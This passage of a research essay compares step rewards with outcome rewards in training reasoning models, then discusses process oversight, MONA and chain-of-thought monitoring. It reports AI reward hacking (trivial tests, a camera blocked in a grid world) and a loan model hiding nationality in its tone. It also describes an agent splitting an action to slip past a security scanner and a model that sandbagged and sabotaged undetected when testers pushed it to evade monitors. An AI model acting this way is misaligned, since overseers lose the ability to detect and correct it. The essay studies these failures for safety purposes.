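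But 2.4% is far below the 49.8% that the untrained model scores when shown four worked examples. Mixed credit should make training inefficient, but it is harder to see why it would destroy abilities the model already had. The method seems prone to collapse. In another experiment, which kept the cuts at points of uncertainty and normalised the PRM scores within each group of answers, accuracy rose at first, then dropped to nearly 0% from the sixth pass through the data. The paper's table still lists 64.0% for this version, presumably from a checkpoint saved before the drop. So the figures for random and equal cuts may partly reflect when each run became unstable. Repeated runs with full accuracy curves would settle this, and they would take little compute at this size.

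The method always makes five cuts, which may also be too few for longer traces. DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition problems average 8,793 tokens. Five cuts would divide a trace of that length into six segments averaging nearly 1,500 tokens each, long enough to contain several mistakes and their corrections.

### What the scores cost

*PRPO* also gives a rare measurement of the overhead. Adding a 7-billion-parameter PRM increased the time for one training update of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, or by 73%. The PRM ran on eight H200 processors, apparently in addition to the eight that trained the policy.

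Whether a PRM increases the total compute used for training depends on how much faster the policy learns. If a PRM cut the number of updates to 30%, as Cheng and colleagues report for PURE, training would take about half the time on twice as many processors, so total processor time would be roughly the same. *PRPO* also reports that when three training runs shared one PRM, an update took only 84.0 seconds, which would reduce total processor time by a little over a quarter. These figures come from different systems, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that running a discriminative PRM is practical for short answers. The rollouts needed to label its training data require separate compute, often more than running the PRM does.

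### Keeping steps out of the reward

Two methods from 2026 use a verifier's assessments of the steps without giving each step its own reward. The simpler one, *Step-GRPO* by Li, Wang and colleagues, combines the step scores into one reward for the whole answer, weighting early steps somewhat more, and uses it in GRPO alongside rewards for accuracy and format. The formula also reduces this reward as the number of steps $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\ln(n+e)$, to discourage needlessly long reasoning.

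This makes the number of steps matter again. If every step scores 0.90, an answer with 150 steps receives 0.18, one with 6 steps receives 0.42 and one with a single step receives 0.69. If layout determines the steps, a policy could raise its reward by leaving out line breaks, as one did in Cheng's experiment. The reported results do at least show real shortening. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 11,815 tokens per answer to 2,779, while accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, a gain of two to three problems on a 30-problem test. Li and colleagues estimate the training cost at $38.

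*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives the policy the verifier's comments to read. A policy and a generative verifier train together, and both receive only outcome rewards, the policy for right answers and the verifier for judging correctly whether an answer is right. When the verifier recognises that the policy has failed, its comments identify the first faulty step. The policy then tries again from that step and from every earlier one. On the pencil problem, it would restart at lines 1, 2 and 3, and at line 3 it would read the comment that 30 × 5 is not 120.

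Restarting from several places makes an inexact boundary less harmful. If the verifier places an error at line 4 when it is actually in line 3, one of the restarts still begins early enough to correct it. A useless comment also does limited damage, because if all the new attempts fail, they receive equal rewards and don't affect training.

Starting from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, STRIDE reached 84.6% on MATH500, RL Tango reached 81.4%, and GRPO with an answer check reached 74.6%. RL Tango turns the verifier's comments into numerical step rewards. On four tests of logic, code, common sense and tables, STRIDE averaged 64.9%, RL Tango 61.1% and GRPO 57.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added step rewards to STRIDE, its accuracy on MATH500 fell to 82.6%.

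That drop is ten problems out of 500, so it is suggestive at most. It fits DeepSeek's preference for outcome rewards, although the process feedback remains. The comparison with GRPO is uneven, because all the models had 200 policy updates but STRIDE also trained a verifier. Some of the benefit comes from the restarts alone, since accuracy was 79.1% with restarts from several points but no comments.

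### The missing test at scale

None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of DeepSeek's verdict.

| System | Largest policy trained | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 5 passes through the data in the main comparison |
| PURE | 7 billion | 500 to 1,000 updates |
| PRPO | 7 billion | 4 to 8 passes through 12,000 problems |
| Step-GRPO | 1.5 billion | 3,300 updates |
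| STRIDE | 8 billion | 200 policy updates |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 10,400 updates |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had more than 80 times as many parameters as the largest of the other policies. Its updates used 512 answers each, as PURE's did, so the two runs can be compared by number of updates. PURE's PRM-only training began to fail at update 270, which is less than 3% of the length of DeepSeek's run. The version with some known answers stayed stable, but for no more than 1,000 updates. DeepSeek also allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens late in training, compared with 8,192 in PURE and 2,048 in PRPO.

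Step rewards could work better or worse at larger scale. A stronger policy might find a PRM's weaknesses sooner, and longer training gives it more chances to do so. But a larger PRM might have fewer weaknesses, and a single reward for the whole answer is least effective at locating errors in long traces. Gao and colleagues list testing only small models as a limitation of their study. Li and colleagues observe that PRMs remain less common than GRPO-style training in commercial systems, which is consistent with DeepSeek's judgment but could also mean that few companies have tried the newer remedies. The published experiments show that step rewards can be stable in small models, but they do not test the large-scale setting that DeepSeek's verdict concerns.

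### Agents

An agent is a model that acts over many turns, for instance by searching the web, running code or browsing an online shop, and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Each step therefore ends when the environment responds. A tool call, for example, ends when the tool returns its output, so nobody has to decide whether a blank line marks a new step.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* builds on this by giving each action a reward of the same form as PRIME's:

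$$r(a_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far, $a_t$ is its next action and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier version of the policy. The reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, where one attempt turned out better than the other. It predicts that attempt 1 is better with probability

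$$P = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(a_t^1) - \sum_t r(a_t^2)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the actions in the first attempt have rewards of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and those in the second have 0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability is 0.82. If the first attempt was in fact better, training pushes this probability higher. No one labels a single action, and because the method needs only a comparison between attempts, the outcome doesn't have to be simply right or wrong.

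Treating each action as a step answers DeepSeek's objection better than any rule for cutting text, because the boundary is a real event outside the model. But the policy still controls how many actions it takes, and it can open the same file twice or split one command into three. Summing ordinary PRM scores over actions therefore encourages the same padding that Gao and colleagues saw, though here the padding also slows the run.

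Actions also vary greatly in what they contain. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a single tool call, weighing and rejecting several plans. If the action's reward covers all of that text, the model is penalized for soundly rejecting one plan as well as for choosing a bad one afterward. If the developer divides the text into smaller steps, they again have to decide where each step ends.

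Some units of work span several actions. To find a bug, an agent might search the code, open two files and run a test that fails. The failed test may be the most useful of the four actions because it shows where the bug is, but it helps only if the agent uses the result. To reward the subgoal "find the bug", a developer has to decide which actions belong to it, and the environment doesn't mark where the subgoal began or ended.

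## What the dispute implies for process-based oversight

Process-based oversight means supervising how an AI system reaches its result, not only the result. Scoring steps with a PRM is one way to do this, and some researchers developed PRMs partly for safety. If DeepSeek is right that step rewards are impractical at scale, process-based oversight would have one fewer method, and how much that matters depends on what the steps were meant to do.

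### The safety case for supervising process

*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for literature review, gives an early version of the argument. It distinguishes two reasons for trusting a piece of work. Similar work may have turned out well before, or people may understand each part and see why the whole should succeed. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its modules, although they had never seen an earlier copy succeed.

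Ought sees two advantages in supervising process. Process supervision can work on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts over several decades. It also leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. A capable enough system that learns from outcomes will eventually tamper with a sensor if that raises its score with less effort than doing the task.

Uesato and Lightman both hoped that process supervision would favour reasoning people can understand and endorse. An outcome reward, by contrast, can reinforce unacceptable methods if they produce a good result. The pencil problem offers no opportunity for misconduct, but a model that manages a company's accounts could meet its target by falsifying an entry.

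Ought sees the fundamental problem as reducing a long task to short subtasks that each make sense independently. For example, in finding out whether iron supplements help, one subtask is to decide whether a study was a randomised trial. The designer can choose how to divide the task, or the system can choose as it works. These subtasks can be much larger than the steps of a PRM, and they don't have to be identified by line breaks. But someone still has to find suitable subtasks in each domain, which is close to the difficulty DeepSeek raised.

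### Three jobs for a step

The arguments for process supervision give steps three separate jobs, and only one of them calls for fine divisions.

| Job | What the boundaries have to do | Does it need a fine-grained definition for every domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an error | Separate the faulty text from the sound text around it | It needs fine divisions, but each domain can have its own convention |
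| Limit how far ahead training rewards planning | Mark the point after which later rewards no longer count | No |
| Give a person something small enough to check | Keep each piece within what the reviewer can judge | No, but the right size depends on the task and the reviewer |

DeepSeek's objection applies most directly to locating errors, although a written critique can do part of that job without any boundaries.

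The right step size for human checking has little to do with the number of tokens. A programmer may manage to check 40 lines of familiar code, while a single sentence recommending a drug may rest on studies the reviewer has never read. A developer could plant errors in pieces of output of different sizes and measure how many the reviewers catch. That would take work in every domain, but it would give a usable size without a general definition of a step.

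### Approving actions in advance

Steps can also limit planning, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA*. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action at step $i$ with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

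where $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training is myopic because it optimizes each action only for the reward at that step, though the approval term accounts for the action's expected later effects. The policy can still learn long plans, but mainly ones whose steps make sense to the overseer beforehand.

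In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first wrote a summary of the application, and a second model penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Gemini then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always rewarded, while deciding by the applicant's finances was rewarded only 70% of the time.

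A decision that agreed with the data earned 1, and any other decision earned −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times (-1) = 0.40$$

whereas a model that used nationality could reach 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the average above 0.40, even though the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone and to reject applications with doubtful summaries. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the model's performance. With MONA, the model received the same rewards at each step but reached only about 0.40, and changing the nationality made no difference.

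Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA credit the summary differently. Suppose a slanted summary leads to an average decision reward of 1 and a neutral one to 0.40, and neither receives a penalty. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the slanted summary 0.60 more credit. MONA gives both summaries 0, so training doesn't favour the slanted one.

Step rewards alone don't provide MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps, process supervision favours a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward. Their argument applies to the process version of GRPO, which adds up the rewards for a step and all later ones. Uesato's procedure was closer to MONA because it treated each step as a separate episode. DeepSeek would therefore not have gained this protection by simply adding a PRM to its answer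 check, however well it had defined the steps.

MONA also requires that approval not depend on observing what happens after the action, which rules out labels from rollouts, including Math-Shepherd's. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar signal on the loan task by letting a frozen model finish each episode and using the result as approval. The policy learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model took nationality into account, and the reward hack returned.

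This is a problem for one of the better replies to DeepSeek, which is to score each step by how much it changes the chance of success. That method lets a developer divide a trace into steps anywhere, but the developer estimates the chance of success from outcomes. In mathematics this may reduce safety only slightly, since an exact answer check is hard to game. In a task with a poor outcome measure, it brings back the incentive that MONA removes. A PRM trained on human judgments could supply approval instead, but it would bring the labelling cost DeepSeek complained about.

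### How much planning fits inside a step

MONA's steps can be coarse. Like an agent's actions, they end when the environment responds or the policy receives a reward, so a step might be one turn of dialogue or one web request. In the loan experiment, one step was an entire summary.

But the length of a step determines how much planning can take place without separate approval, as another of the experiments shows. A model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it chose a list already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it learned to write more varied tests, and its programs did better on a separate set of tests.

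If the model had written the tests and the program in one step, for one combined reward, the whole scheme would have fitted inside that step and MONA would have given no protection. Even with two steps, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the model could cheat within the second by writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test.

Reasoning models raise the same problem, because they can write thousands of tokens before they act. If a step ends only when the model replies, those tokens could include a plan for misleading the overseer about that reply. Approving the reply would then reinforce the whole step, including the plan.

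Farquhar and colleagues studied how far ahead an agent can safely look in a small grid world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, for a total reward of nearly 2.

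Rewarding the agent only for its next move, with good approval, produced the intended behaviour. The more moves the agent could plan over, the more often it blocked the camera. When blocking the camera required two or three boxes, the agent could plan further ahead before it learned the hack. A developer with a real task won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they can't use this result to choose a safe planning horizon. Approval quality also matters, because with noisier approval the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task.

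A developer who wants shorter steps could cut a reasoning trace every few hundred tokens and approve each piece separately. The position of the cuts would hardly matter for limiting planning. But the overseer still has to judge each piece, and half a calculation may be impossible to judge, so very short steps again need meaningful boundaries.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step an overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. These requirements can conflict. An overseer might need to see an entire deployment script to understand it, but running the script might already do the harm. Farquhar and colleagues expect the required step size to be a strong and uncertain constraint for strongly superhuman systems.

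MONA also reduces performance by discouraging good strategies that an overseer can't recognise in advance, such as the surprising move that the program AlphaGo used to beat a Go champion in 2016. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it. MONA removes an incentive that reinforcement learning creates, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model could still pursue a hack because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

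### Oversight that reads the whole trace

DeepSeek rejected PRMs, but it still used a form of process oversight when training DeepSeek-R1, without dividing the reasoning into steps. The helpfulness reward was not based on the reasoning, partly to avoid interfering with it, while the harmlessness reward was based on a single judgment of the full response, including the reasoning. The harmlessness reward targeted harmful content, which is a much narrower concern than whether the model reached its answer by acceptable means.

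In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model also reads the whole trace, looking for signs of misconduct such as a plan to deceive the user or cheat on a test. The monitor can quote a suspicious sentence without dividing the reasoning into steps. Like a verifier that checks a whole trace for correctness, the monitor can miss things in a long text. Monitoring also depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

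Scoring an agent's steps separately can miss misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, in limited internal use, that could work alone for very long periods. When a security scanner blocked one of the model's actions, the model split the action into parts that the scanner didn't recognise. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something that nobody would approve.

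A precise definition of a step would not have helped a reviewer who judged each action alone, because the error was in how the actions fitted together. Dividing them more finely could have made the error harder to see. But the reasoning trace revealed it, because the model wrote explicitly there, and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but limited evidence for monitoring whole sequences, because OpenAI gives no detection rate and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in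 the replays.

The incident also shows a gap in MONA's protection. An overseer who doesn't recognise what a series of actions adds up to can approve every part of a bad plan. By limiting the planning horizon, MONA would stop training from rewarding the early actions for the plan's eventual success, but it wouldn't make the overseer notice the plan. Monitoring the sequence addresses that separate failure.

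### The risk of rewarding the trace

A monitor's verdict can serve as a warning to people or as a reward in training. Using it as a reward is riskier because a policy can avoid a penalty for bad reasoning either by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it and leaving the evidence out of the trace.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.60 on average and a reward hack earns 1.00. A monitor subtracts 1.00 whenever the trace reveals the hack. An open hack then earns 0, but a hidden hack still earns 1.00. If the policy ever tries hiding the hack, training will favour hidden hacks over both open hacks and honest attempts. The developer may then see fewer warnings and conclude that the model has improved.

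Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to spread. They advise against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning over a whole task unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

The loan experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to pass information secretly, but weaker evidence that the penalty for mentioning nationality taught it to do so. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and encoded it in the tone of the summary. They suggest that the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision was therefore enough to produce the hidden code, and removing the monitor from the reward would probably not have prevented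 it.

Process rewards could teach a model to hide its reasoning, which is a reason for caution even if developers could define steps perfectly. The risk comes from rewarding the trace, which both a PRM and a single harmlessness score do. Better step boundaries would identify more precisely which text the policy should change, but they wouldn't ensure that the underlying behaviour changed.

The pressure on a policy to hide its reasoning probably depends on what the reward penalises. A PRM that marks 30 × 5 = 120 as wrong creates little such pressure, because correcting the product also helps the policy reach the right answer. A reward that penalises suspicious intentions creates more, because those intentions may lead to more reward if they go undetected. The experiments on mathematical PRMs test accuracy, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

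### Monitoring in 2026

Developers can't take readable traces for granted. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which made it harder for them to hide things from a monitor. It warned that this could change, and that if models learned to reshape their reasoning when they detected monitoring, safety tests could overestimate how well they behave.

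By September, part of that had happened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

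These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it evades monitoring in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that has to write out a long plan has more to conceal.

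OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better overall than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would also reduce them. The two findings are therefore hard to interpret separately, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

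The overview doesn't identify a cause for the decline in monitorability, so it provides no evidence that process rewards caused it or that avoiding them would have prevented it. Greater general ability alone might give a model more control over what it writes.

OpenAI has nevertheless increased its reliance on monitoring that does not require a separate score for each reasoning step. In August, after its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) how it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. For Astra, it monitors full trajectories internally, including chains of thought. It also monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computation.

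A change in how models compute could also weaken trace-based oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more work before it writes the next token, and that work doesn't appear in the text. Safety experts raised the alarm because they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They were not necessarily claiming that Astra's own reasoning had become harder to monitor.

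Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If reasoning moves out of the text, PRMs and chain-of-thought monitors both lose access to it. An overseer could still approve individual actions, since an agent still has to send the email or run the command, but would know less about why the agent chose them.

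### If step rewards fail

If step rewards failed at scale, it would be a loss for process-based oversight. Monitoring can reveal bad reasoning, but it doesn't make training favour good reasoning, which Lightman hoped process supervision would do. If developers reward only results, a model has no direct incentive to reach them by means that people would accept, and monitoring has to catch any bad reasoning that training encourages.

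Ought anticipated that competition would push developers towards optimising for outcomes, because a developer can almost always improve a system on a chosen measure by optimising all its parts together for that measure. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings, and people can no longer check them one at a time. DeepSeek's success with outcome rewards fits this prediction. Developers who use MONA face the same pressure, because it gives up some measured reward for safety.

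Step rewards are only one form of process-based oversight. MONA can use whole actions as steps, and a monitor can read a trace without dividing it, so DeepSeek's objection to fine-grained steps applies to neither method. The main weakness of MONA is that an overseer may approve a bad action, and the main weakness of monitoring is that a model may leave its real reasons out of the trace.

Giving up step rewards could help monitoring by removing one source of pressure on a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. The benefit would be partial, since the loan experiment suggests that an outcome reward alone can lead to hidden reasoning. A developer who used a PRM only to rank finished answers or alert a reviewer could still locate errors with it, without putting direct pressure on the policy's reasoning.

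Losing step-by-step scoring would matter most for tasks like Ought's long-range forecasts, where no outcome arrives in time to train on. Developers can't check the answer, as DeepSeek does, so they have to reward something about the work itself. A reviewer could still approve larger pieces, such as the choice of evidence or a forecast's main assumption, without scoring every line. That depends on how well the reviewer can judge those pieces, and a mistake inside one of them may go unnoticed.
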